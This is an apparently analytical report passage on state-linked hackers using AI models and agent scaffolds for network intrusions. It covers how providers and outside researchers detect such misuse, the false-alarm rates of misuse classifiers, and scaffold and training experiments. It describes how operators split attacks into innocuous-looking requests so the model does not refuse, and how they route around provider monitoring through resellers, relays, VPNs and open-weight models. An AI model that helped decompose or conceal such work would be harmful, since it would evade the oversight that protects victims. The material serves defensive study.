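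Officials also said that AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That fits what Artex does, but it assumes that the same hackers were behind all three breaches. If the main link between the breaches is the use of Artex, three unrelated groups could have left the same trace. The timing is also weak evidence of a single group, because the breaches came to light within about a week of each other, shortly after the FBI alert told organisations what to look for, and the reports date only one of the attacks.

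It is also unclear how much of the work Artex did. It might have handled the break-ins from start to finish, or only found openings that people then exploited by hand. Anthropic published an uncertain estimate of the model's share of the work in the 2025 campaign, but there is no such estimate for these breaches, nor any account of which stages the hackers automated.

### Denials, silence and a wrong word in a headline

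Beijing routinely denies hacking American agencies. The Chinese embassy in Washington, the White House and the FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters about the December report, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The CIA had also declined to comment in November. At that point, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed the use of Artex or named a culprit, and nobody had published indicators of compromise.

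Many of the December articles retold the New York Times report. Reuters could not verify it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) noted that some intrusions remained unconfirmed. The Times wrote that it was unclear how significant the breaches were.

The Jerusalem Post's headline referred to "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the Reuters article beneath it called them only "sensitive networks". That description is fair for an intelligence system full of unclassified material and a police database. "Classified" contradicts the November accounts of the intelligence system, and the article gave no new evidence for it.

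Reuters also mentioned a Financial Times report, published the same day, that Anthropic and OpenAI themselves remained vulnerable to attacks by state-backed hackers. Neither article said that Chinese hackers had stolen an American model and used it against the CIA, though someone who read the two together might conclude this.

A days-long failure of the National Security Agency's classified network that month added to the confusion. CyberScoop counted an incident at the agency among the recent intrusions, but the Times reported that officials did not blame a cyberattack for the network failure. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, played down the breach of the crime database on television on 22 November, saying that the FBI was dealing with it "in the ordinary course". The public did not yet know that hackers had also entered a system used by his office.

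## What the providers could and could not see

Nobody has said publicly which model the hackers used against the US agencies, so it is unclear whether any AI provider could have noticed them. Much of the evidence about the 2024 and 2025 cases came from the companies that ran the models. In several of the 2026 cases, outsiders published the first evidence, usually because the hackers had left a server open to the internet.

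### Who found each operation

Anthropic had an unusually full view of GTG-1002, including how fast it worked and the stolen data that Claude sorted. The operators had named their targets to Claude, so Anthropic could warn organisations that might not have noticed anything.

Outsiders got a very different view of one operation, made public in April 2026, through the operator's open server. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes how the operator scanned millions of systems and carried out more than 900 successful attacks, using Claude Code to help run the work. The operator attacked whatever was vulnerable, then concentrated on the more valuable victims. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026) reports that the server held more than 13,000 files and had been active since at least September 2025.

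The table compares this case with the main ones covered so far. The third column gives the delay from the earliest activity investigators have dated, so the real delays may be longer.

| Case | Who found it, and how | Time to discovery | What the model provider could establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups, February 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI, by matching servers Microsoft already tracked | Not published | What the groups asked for, but not how they used the answers |
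| Vietnam campaign, August 2025 | Anthropic's analysts, while searching for suspicious use | Not published, but the campaign lasted nine months | The operator's requests and the apparent victims |
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | CERT-UA, from reports of suspicious emails | 10 to 39 days after Google's first sighting in June | Requests made with access tokens that were probably stolen |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic, through an automated detection system | Within two weeks of the first confirmed attack | Requests, outputs, pace, and stolen data that Claude handled |
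| Bissa scanner, April 2026 | Outside researchers, from an open server | At least six months | Any requests sent to its model, but not the scanner's own traffic |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek, June 2026 | Hunt.io, by searching for servers like those of known malware | 24 days | Depends on which company's server answered the requests |
| Zhuhai operator, May 2026 | Unit 42, from files the agent exposed; OpenAI separately flagged an account | Not published | For OpenAI, the requests it refused, but not the work done on DeepSeek's model |
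| SecFlow, July 2026 | Hunt.io, from an open folder | At least 70 days | Any requests that the operator's own relays passed on |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Google, from an open server | Not published | Requests to hosted models, but none to models the operator ran locally |

Two weeks is fast for espionage, where intruders can stay in a network for years, but slow compared with the attacks themselves. Even if each break-in took four hours, an attacker could carry out 84 in a row in two weeks, and GTG-1002 worked on several targets at once.

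The table can't show whether providers or outsiders are better at finding state hackers, because open servers expose the careless operators and providers can report only the accounts they recognise. Providers kept finding cases in 2026. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic broke up a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign against Ukraine.

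Unit 42 found the Zhuhai operation after the AI system made a mistake, but OpenAI's own systems had also flagged an account. CybersecAsia (2026) wrote that the operation came to light only after the mistake, and press accounts like this can make it seem that providers detected less than they did. Among the 2026 cases in the table, this is the only one where a provider and an outside investigator are publicly known to have noticed the operator independently. If the two kinds of search seldom find the same operators, there may be many that neither has found, although nine cases are too few for an estimate.

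The response also depends on who finds the operation. A provider can close an account within minutes of deciding that it is malicious, but an outside researcher can only warn people. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* dates the search that found the Hong Kong servers to 10 June 2026, in the middle of the five days covered by the Claude Code records. Hunt.io warned the victims 26 days later. In the meantime the operators were still maintaining their servers, and renewed the security certificates on 18 or 19 June. Some delay was unavoidable because Hunt.io had to read thousands of files and identify the victims.

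### Why one request gives little away

GTG-1002's framework split each attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own, according to Anthropic. Suppose a group is stealing a ministry's staff records. In separate sessions, it asks Claude to identify the software version a website runs, check whether a password works on an internal system, and list 500 employees by department. An IT administrator might make all of these requests in an ordinary week. They look like an attack only to someone who can see that the website, the password and the list belong to the same ministry, and that the user doesn't work there.

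Claude often had no better information about the overall attack. Each sub-agent session contained only what the framework supplied, so Claude carried out parts of the attack, in Anthropic's words, "without access to the broader malicious context". Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good if the harm is not visible in any single request.

A provider therefore has to connect requests within a session, across an account's sessions, and across accounts that may belong to the same people. It can attempt this using records that include payment details, connection data and timing. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. The first alert evidently did not reveal the whole operation, because Anthropic kept finding and closing more accounts over the next ten days.

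The number of suspicious behaviours on an account is a poor guide to how dangerous it is unless the provider can also see how they connect. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the full version of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, compares GTG-1002 with the others. The group used 30 of the techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. The median account used 16, but dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium-risk had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts exceeded 30 techniques. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

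Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account, but not a good one. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole set. An alarm triggered only by lateral movement would have missed the other 778 accounts, or 93.5% of the set.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way it chained its techniques together. The score also counts the damage done and what Anthropic knew about the attacker. Much of that information would have come from the investigation, so the score does not show that the method would have picked out the group on the first day.

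Outside investigators have the same difficulty connecting evidence. Hunt.io's systems copied a folder from SecFlow's main AI server on 15 May 2026, according to *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*. Seventy days passed before they copied a second folder, from another server, that contained the clue connecting the two.

### How a good classifier produces mostly false alarms

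State-run accounts are rare, which makes them hard to find even with an accurate classifier. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

Suppose 1,000,000 accounts do security work on a provider's service and states run 20 of them. A misuse classifier flags 95% of the state-run accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 19 state-run accounts and about 5,000 others, so about one in 264 flagged accounts is state-run.

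At half an hour per flagged account, an analyst would need about 2,500 hours to check them all, which is more than a year of full-time work. If the provider banned every flagged account without checking, it would cut off about 263 innocent customers for each state-run account it closed.

The table shows the effect of improving different parts of the provider's system. The last row adds a second check to the original classifier, such as evidence linking an account to a known attack server. The check is assumed to confirm 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones.

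| System | State-run accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 19 | About 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 20 | About 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
| Original classifier plus a second check | About 15 | About 50 | 23% |

Catching every state-run account barely changes the analysts' workload, because nearly all of it comes from false alarms. The second check helps far more, although it misses four real cases. It would help less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, as both might when a penetration tester looks like an attacker.

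Analysts can find some of the accounts a classifier misses by linking them to accounts it catches. If a state group spread its work over five accounts, and a classifier had an independent 50% chance of catching each one, all five would escape detection only one time in 32. In practice, the accounts would probably run the same scaffold and look much alike, so a classifier that missed one would be more likely to miss the others.

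In practice, some of the million accounts would belong to criminals, whom a provider also wants to find, so not all of the 5,000 flags would be wasted. Unlike in the example, real providers don't know how many state-run accounts they have, so they can't calculate the share they catch. Anthropic had already identified all 832 accounts in its study, so they don't indicate how many it missed.

### Where the provider's view ends

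A provider cannot see what an attacker does on another company's model. In September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported Google's finding that a Chinese espionage group had used a program to switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex, and had used them to write custom attack scripts and phishing messages. If the group split a campaign among them, each provider would have seen only a part that looked less serious than the whole. Mishcon de Reya says capable attackers may avoid monitoring by choosing open-weight models or other providers, in which case Anthropic's study of banned accounts probably understates what the best of them do.

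Even when requests reach a provider, they may come through a reseller's account or a stolen one, so the provider sees the conversation but links it to the wrong customer. A reseller's account may mix requests from hundreds of people, which hides patterns that would stand out in one person's account. Relays can hide the customer in a similar way. The Zhuhai operator used another company's relays, and SecFlow's operator ran private relays alongside direct connections to official services.

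An attacker who uses a hosted model can't delete the provider's copy of his requests, even if he wipes his own machine. The Zhuhai operator had limited the records that Codex kept on the server, but Unit 42 notes that this setting did not affect the logs in OpenAI's safety systems.

Much of an intrusion happens outside the model, in scanners and scripts whose results never reach the provider. A person may also carry out the most delicate steps by hand.

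Providers have even more difficulty establishing a user's identity and authority, even when they can read what the user writes. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian propaganda group that had set up a fake think tank in Latin America. The group mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI could read the reports but did not know who the superior was. In most cases, it did not see the group use its models to make the propaganda itself. The evidence also indicated that the think tank's local employees didn't know they were working for Russians, so they could not have told OpenAI this if asked.

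If a user claimed to be testing a client's network, the provider could ask for the contract, but would then have to check that it was genuine and covered the systems under attack.

Finally, providers could not see what happened inside the victim's network, and a model's reports of success can be false. The victim's logs could show whether an attack succeeded, but the provider has no right to look at them, and a victim who has not noticed the attack has no reason to share them.

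### The British findings of November 2026

Government agencies that assist victims see these attacks from the victims' side. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

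The agency attributed the falling cost of these attacks mainly to the wide availability of attack frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the channel programs use to send requests to a model.) Open models and illegal resellers are two of the places where providers see least.

The NCSC gave no figures in the findings that Martin reports, so it is unclear how many attackers used each route. Providers could in principle find and close resellers' accounts, but changes to their own services don't affect someone running a downloaded model. If most attackers have already moved to open-weight models, better monitoring of Claude or ChatGPT would mainly catch those who have not.

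Artex was the framework getting the most attention at the time, and was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC named five others, including Cairn and PentAGI, and expected different tools to "come and go". It found that the frameworks worked faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively and learned from failures immediately, but did not exploit new kinds of weakness.

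Like Google and Microsoft, the NCSC found the frameworks noisy, but it warned that later ones might be quieter. An organisation can notice a burst of automated requests on its own systems without knowing which model sent them or who pays for it. The victim's own monitoring is therefore a more promising way to detect attacks that no provider can see. The NCSC wrote that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

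### What the providers changed

After GTG-1002, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It was also working on ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic was developing signals for behaviour that the MITRE catalogue doesn't cover well, such as a model carrying out many steps by itself, changing direction after a failure, or working through tools connected by MCP.

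Its most capable models also had safeguards that immediately blocked some requests, such as those for ransomware or large-scale data theft. Blocking a request stops the model from helping with it, whereas a ban after an investigation can only prevent further help. But blocking works best when the request is openly malicious. GTG-1002 avoided making such requests, so investigators would still have needed to do the slower work of connecting the group's activity.

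Guru and colleagues give no error rates for any of these systems. They report that the share of banned accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. They allow for two explanations, that attackers were making more dangerous use of Claude and that Anthropic had become better at spotting them.

The September 2026 report is more encouraging. Anthropic wrote that the misuse cases in it involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that none involved the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models except one case of illicit distillation. Stricter safeguards on those models may have kept attackers away. However, attackers had much less time to misuse Anthropic's most capable model, which the company was still studying in early June before releasing it to the wider public. The report also covers only a selection of notable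 cases that Anthropic detected, so it would not include a group that escaped detection.

Banning an account stops the attackers from using it and forces them to spend time and money on another or switch to a different model. It does not remove them from the victims' networks.

Warnings to victims can deal with that, if they arrive in time and the victims act on them. Anthropic notified organisations affected by GTG-1002, but did not report how many found and removed the intruders. Anthropic also shares technical traces and findings with governments and other companies, and OpenAI passed on information about its October propaganda cases to the authorities. Sharing can help when a campaign is split across several models, because another provider may recognise a server or an email address. There is good evidence that it works in individual cases, such as the five groups of February 2024, which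 OpenAI found through Microsoft's records.

Providers also restrict access by country. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators in its October case got around this with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from another country. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the same of a separate group in August. These cases show that a regional block doesn't stop a determined group, but not how many less determined users it turned away. The block may also make detection harder, because it gives users in an excluded country a reason to buy from resellers, where the provider can't tell a curious student from a military unit.

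An identity check makes it harder to open large numbers of accounts under invented names, but a state can use real people and real companies. A contractor that tests networks for paying clients and also works for an intelligence service would pass a check on its registration and staff. The check would be more useful once a provider had linked the company to an attack and wanted to keep it from coming back.

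Vetted access applies such checks to the most dangerous abilities and leaves ordinary users alone. Anthropic handles some requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defensive specialists keep using its models for this work. Through Project Glasswing, it studies what its strongest model can do in an attack before releasing the model widely. Vetting may be the best available measure against a group like GTG-1002, whose operators only had to say that they worked for a security firm. With vetting, they would have had to become such a firm, steal a firm's account, or use a weaker model.

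It is still hard to say how well these safeguards work. A provider could test them by hiring people to imitate state groups on its service without telling its investigators. If it published the share of testers the investigators caught and the number of legitimate accounts they wrongly flagged, outsiders could judge the safeguards on more than the cases the provider chooses to describe.

### The cost to customers

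To connect requests across months and accounts, a provider has to read, or at least analyse, the work of people who have done nothing wrong. After Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002, the blogger mbgsec (2025) asked, "So Anthropic can just decide to read your stuff?" and objected to treating everyone who tries to get around the company's content rules as a malicious actor.

The complaint has some merit. In the worked example, investigators would review about 5,000 innocent accounts to find 19 state-run ones. Many of the innocent accounts would belong to penetration testers, whose conversations can include clients' unfixed security flaws and working passwords, which the testers may have promised to keep confidential. The provider's logs would also become a valuable target for state-run groups.

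People who have never used the service can lose privacy too. When Claude sorted stolen data for GTG-1002, that data passed through Anthropic's servers. Investigators needed some of it to identify the victims, but the people named in the data had not agreed to the investigation.

How long a provider keeps conversations affects both privacy and detection. Under a 30-day limit, an analyst who became suspicious in the ninth month of a campaign like the one against Vietnam could read only the last 30 days of conversations, unless the provider had set suspicious ones aside for longer. Keeping everything for a year would preserve more evidence but reduce every other customer's privacy. A narrower option is to keep summaries of account activity for a long time and full conversations only for accounts that a classifier has flagged, though this again depends on the classifier's accuracy.

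The more immediate problem for honest testers is losing the tool. A provider that mistakes a tester for an attacker can stop a job halfway through, and the tester may have to explain a client's confidential project to get access back. Vetting reduces this problem for people who pass, but it favours established companies over students, independent researchers and testers in countries where the provider doesn't operate. Some of those left out would turn to open-weight models, as the attackers do, and the provider could not see what either group did there.

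## Whether the surrounding software was enough

Providers' records show how people use a model. A government that wanted to keep civilian AI out of military hands might also want to inspect the models to see whether anyone had retrained one for military use. In the reported cases, an inspection would probably have found no retraining, because the operators worked on the scaffold, the software around the model, and apparently did not change the model itself. Whether the scaffold was enough depends on how much hacking skill the model already had and what else the operators' employers supplied.

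### The argument from unchanged weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters. The argument that a scaffold is enough goes like this:

1. The operators did not change the weights of a civilian model.
2. They added only tools, a way of dividing up the work, and a memory of earlier results.
3. The combination carried out real espionage for a state.
4. A civilian model can therefore become an operational capability without any trace in its weights.

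The claim that the model's weights were unchanged is very well supported for GTG-1002. The group used Claude through Anthropic's servers and never had the weights. Anthropic found that the group's own programming went into linking Claude to common tools.

The claim is less certain where operators may have run an open-weight model themselves, as Google suspects UNC6508 did, because anyone who downloads such a model can also retrain it. No investigator has reported that a state-linked group did so, but ruling it out would require comparing the group's copy of the model with the public one, and investigators seldom recover the group's copy.

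Even if the attackers did not change the model's weights, it may already have had much of the ability they needed. Developers train models to read code closely and fix its faults, which is much of what it takes to find a security flaw. The scaffold might therefore have drawn on a skill the model already had rather than created a new one.

### One model in different scaffolds

Researchers can test this by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) did so on 40 practice networks of 22 to 50 machines each. The attacker had to copy out important data on ten networks and take control of important machines on the other 30. The researchers counted a network as a success if the attacker reached at least one of its goals in any of five attempts, each lasting up to 75 minutes.

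The researchers first gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and instructions written with an expert's help. It succeeded on three of the 40 networks. In a closer study of this simple setup with several models, 47% to 90% of the commands had nothing to do with a workable attack. The models also made mistakes in steps that did matter, and their conversations filled with clutter. One command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

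The researchers then put the same model in a scaffold of their own, called Incalmo. The model could request five larger steps instead of writing individual commands: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information, or copy data out. Programs without a language model turned each request into commands. Other programs kept a record of the network and computed possible routes through it. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five attempts. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees.

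This is a large difference for a model whose weights had not changed. But Incalmo's ordinary programs did much of the skilled work, so the difference doesn't mean that the model had the skill all along. Singer and colleagues showed this by removing parts of the scaffold. They first tried ten models with the full scaffold on ten of the networks, and each model succeeded on six to nine of them. When they replaced the five larger steps with 19 small actions, such as reading a file, no model succeeded on any network. The small actions mirrored the ones that Incalmo's programs used, so the models had similar tools but could not combine them well enough.

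In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced all five programs as well as doing the planning, and it failed on all three networks tested. When it replaced only one program, whether it could succeed depended on which one. Much of the expertise in Incalmo was therefore in conventional code that people had written, and the model mainly decided what to do next.

The choice of model made surprisingly little difference to the planning. On nine of the ten networks, small models in Incalmo did better than large ones with only a command line. The main experiments did not test whether a simple fixed program could also have done the planning. The researchers tried Caldera, an established attack tool that uses no language model, and it made little progress. But Caldera has its own tools, so its failure does not show how much the model contributed to Incalmo.

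Some models were not good enough even with the scaffold. Singer and colleagues saw meaningful results only with closed models. In their tests with simpler scaffolds, open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, did not follow instructions and could not run commands correctly. A group relying on those models at the time would have gained little from a better framework.

The networks had no defenders and only publicly known weaknesses, so the result of 37 out of 40 does not predict the success rate of real attacks. Balassone and colleagues did include a defender in their trials, where success depended on the network's layout.

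### Agents and professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) used a real network in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the Stanford study that Michael Coates described to Congress. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers scored each flaw for difficulty and seriousness, and compared what the professionals and the agents found in up to ten hours of work.

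Researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5 in five scaffolds, and it found flaws in only three. It refused the task in MAPTA and got no further than early reconnaissance in Incalmo. It scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex, and 19.4 in a research scaffold called CyAgent. The ARTEMIS score beat five of the ten professionals and the CyAgent score beat none, while the best professional scored 111.4.

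Changing the model also mattered. ARTEMIS scored 95.2, second overall, with a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Moving GPT-5 from CyAgent to ARTEMIS multiplied its score by 2.7, and then replacing GPT-5 with the mixture multiplied the score by another 1.8. In CyAgent, switching from GPT-5 to Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score only from 19.4 to 23.6. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the choice of model matters more in a good scaffold. If so, it makes little sense to credit one percentage of the result to the scaffold and the rest to the model.

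ARTEMIS had an advantage partly because it worked for longer. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent did so in just under two hours. ARTEMIS split the job into sessions, summarised its progress and resumed from the summary, much as GTG-1002's framework did. It also checked findings before submitting them, though only 55% of its submissions were valid when it used GPT-5.

ARTEMIS provides better evidence than Incalmo that a scaffold can help a model use skills it already has. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS missed four flaws that the professionals found. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints, it found each one at least once, so it could do the work but had not identified where to look. On Cybench, a set of short hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. They concluded that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge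 but helps a model plan and carry out long tasks.

The scaffold even affected whether a model would take part. Claude Code refused the job when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, but ARTEMIS used the same model without a refusal. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is in its weights, but the weights were the same in both cases, so inspecting them would not have predicted whether the model would refuse.

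The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have stopped. The study also had too few participants and runs for statistical tests. The gap between 53.2 and 19.4 is large enough to take seriously, but a repeat might well change the order of agents with similar scores.

GTG-1002's framework seems closer to ARTEMIS than to Incalmo. According to Anthropic, Claude researched vulnerabilities, wrote attack code and interpreted the results, so much of the skill was probably in the model. The scaffold kept Claude on the right task long enough to apply that skill.

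### What training adds

The newest evidence that training matters comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese AI developer Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights and did not want them to add to what attackers could already do with freely available models. It therefore removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks the model practised on, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as not to arm hackers").

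Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the comparison close to a controlled experiment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

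Removing the attack material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, which would have raised the score by 57.2 points without the cuts. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement evidently came from other training, perhaps in programming and in working as an agent, which Moonshot had strong commercial reasons to keep.

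Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had a similar experience when it trained its GLM-5.2 model further to improve its coding and agent work. The resulting model, GLM-5.3, also became better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so Z.ai delayed publishing the weights to test the model's safety, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A company trying to make a model better at programming can therefore also add a good deal of hacking skill to the model's weights.

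The table puts these results next to the experiments with scaffolds.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo added | Claude Sonnet 4 | From 3 to 37 of 40 networks |
| Incalmo's larger steps removed | Ten models, each tested with and without them | From 6–9 to 0 of 10 networks |
| CyAgent, Codex or ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | Scores of 19.4, 38.6 and 53.2 |
| GPT-5 replaced by a mixture of models | ARTEMIS | From 53.2 to 95.2 |
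| Attack material removed from training | The rest of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | From 90.5% to 81% of tasks |
| Further training, with the attack material removed | Kimi K3 as the starting point | From 33.3% to 81% of tasks |

The results show that changing either the scaffold or the training can make a very large difference while the other stays the same. The scaffold result (3 to 37) and the training result (33 to 81) come from different tests, so comparing the increases doesn't show which matters more.

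Better training may also reduce the need for elaborate scaffolds. The models that Singer and colleagues tested with a plain command line date from 2025 or earlier. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so newer models would probably need less help than Sonnet 4 did.

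Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that risk increasingly depends on the whole system, including the model's harness, tools and degree of autonomy, and that testing models alone understates the danger. The experiments support this. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, also uses the finding to urge the US to speed up its own AI attack and defence programmes, but whether the US should do so is a separate question.

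### How soon the skill becomes downloadable

A scaffold around a hosted model stops working when the provider closes the account. An open-weight model doesn't have this weakness, so it matters how far behind these models are. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Epoch AI combines the results of several tests into one score. GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

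In July, AISI had reached a similar estimate of four to seven months. In its tests on longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By this measure, a group that wanted to repeat GTG-1002's campaign in the summer of 2026 could have downloaded a model about as good as Opus 4.5, which came out two months after the original campaign.

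The gap has stayed about the same since then, though both groups of models have improved. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new practice networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, even though Moonshot had removed the attack material from Kimi's training. Neither model completed the hardest network.

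Open-weight models can also attack flaws that most users have not yet had a chance to fix. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers would not have to train anything to do the same.

### What the state supplied

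The experiments show that a scaffold can turn a capable model into a tool for breaking into networks. Espionage takes more than breaking in, and people did much of the other work. GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic thinks other teams later took over the access. Somebody also had to know what the government wanted to learn and check what Claude had sorted.

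Operators with no known link to a state, such as the extortionist of August 2025 and the operator of the Bissa scanner, have broken into many organisations with similar help. The break-in therefore does not require a state. A state contributes by choosing victims for their intelligence value, keeping access for months or years, and using the results. None of this changes the model's weights either, but it was part of the capability, along with the scaffold and the model.

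The results were also modest. GTG-1002 broke into at most four targets, and the Zhuhai operator's agent broke into none of the roughly 40 systems it probed. Whether this matters depends on the meaning of "operational capability". A military commander might mean something a unit can rely on for predictable results, and nobody has published evidence that these systems could provide that. If the phrase only means that a system has achieved something in a real operation, GTG-1002's framework qualifies. Even a system that usually fails can be useful to an intelligence service if it gets into a valuable target, such as a foreign ministry.

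The AI's contribution is harder to judge. Chinese groups were breaking into government agencies and telecoms companies long before they had Claude, and there is no record of how the same operators would have done without it. They might have broken into the same four organisations with a larger staff, in which case the scaffold turned a civilian model into a substitute for skilled labour. That would still help an agency short of skilled people a great deal, but the software would not have given the state a capability it had lacked.

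With these corrections, the argument is narrower but still holds. Operators who have a capable civilian model, ordinary hacking tools and an organisation to direct the work can use the model for espionage without changing its weights. The evidence does not show that a scaffold is enough with every model, or that a model and scaffold alone would amount to an espionage service.

### Whether espionage counts as military

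An agreement against the military conversion of civilian models would also need to define "military", and the main cases are awkward for most definitions.

One option is to base the definition on who uses the model. According to Microsoft, APT28 belongs to Russian military intelligence, so its malware would count. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said that GTG-1002's targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian ministry. If the group worked for the ministry, its campaign would not count, but the same campaign by a unit of the Chinese armed forces would. Applying this definition requires knowing who employs the operators, which is what investigators find hardest to establish.

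A definition based on purpose would cover a civilian agency that spies for the armed forces. In the 2026 campaign that used Claude Code with DeepSeek, the operators gathered information about three Taiwanese makers of drones or other uncrewed vehicles, which looks like military intelligence. But they also broke into a system for Afghan citizens' complaints, so the same tools can serve military and non-military purposes on the same day.

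The law of armed conflict sets a much narrower test. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, and copying a database is not usually violent. Of the groups described so far, CyberAv3ngers came closest to meeting this test by interfering with water systems, but OpenAI did not connect ChatGPT to that interference.

The broadest approach defines the activity by what the technology does. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict tools that find security flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. Such rules avoid having to decide who is a soldier, but they can also apply to penetration testers.

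The table applies the four definitions to three cases.

| What makes a use military | GTG-1002 | LAMEHUG | Extortion operation of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user belongs to the armed forces | Only if the operators worked for the military | Yes, if the attribution to APT28 is right | No |
| The purpose is to help the armed forces | Unknown | Very likely, given the war in Ukraine | No |
| The effect is violent | No | No | No |
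| The technology is for breaking into computers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last definition clearly covers GTG-1002, and it also covers ordinary criminals. An agreement meant to stop campaigns like GTG-1002's would work better if it named espionage by state agencies instead of relying on the word "military". Governments might be reluctant to sign such an agreement because nearly all of them conduct espionage.

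### What an inspection of weights would miss

Inspectors could check a model's weights mainly by comparing a state's copy with the version the developer published or by testing what the model can do.

Comparing two copies of a model is easy, because even a tiny change to a file alters its digital fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had retrained the model. But a group that connected Artex, which has no model of its own, to an unmodified DeepSeek model would pass this check. A mismatch would not prove much either, since companies retrain open-weight models for many harmless reasons. With a hosted model, the state has no copy for anyone to inspect, and the provider's copy is the one that every other customer uses.

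Testing would reveal hacking skill, but by late 2026 the best general-purpose models all had it. A copy used by a software company would get the same result as a copy used by an intelligence agency. The result would also depend on the inspectors' scaffold. If they had tested Sonnet 4 with only a command line, they would have seen it fail on 37 of 40 networks and might have called it harmless.

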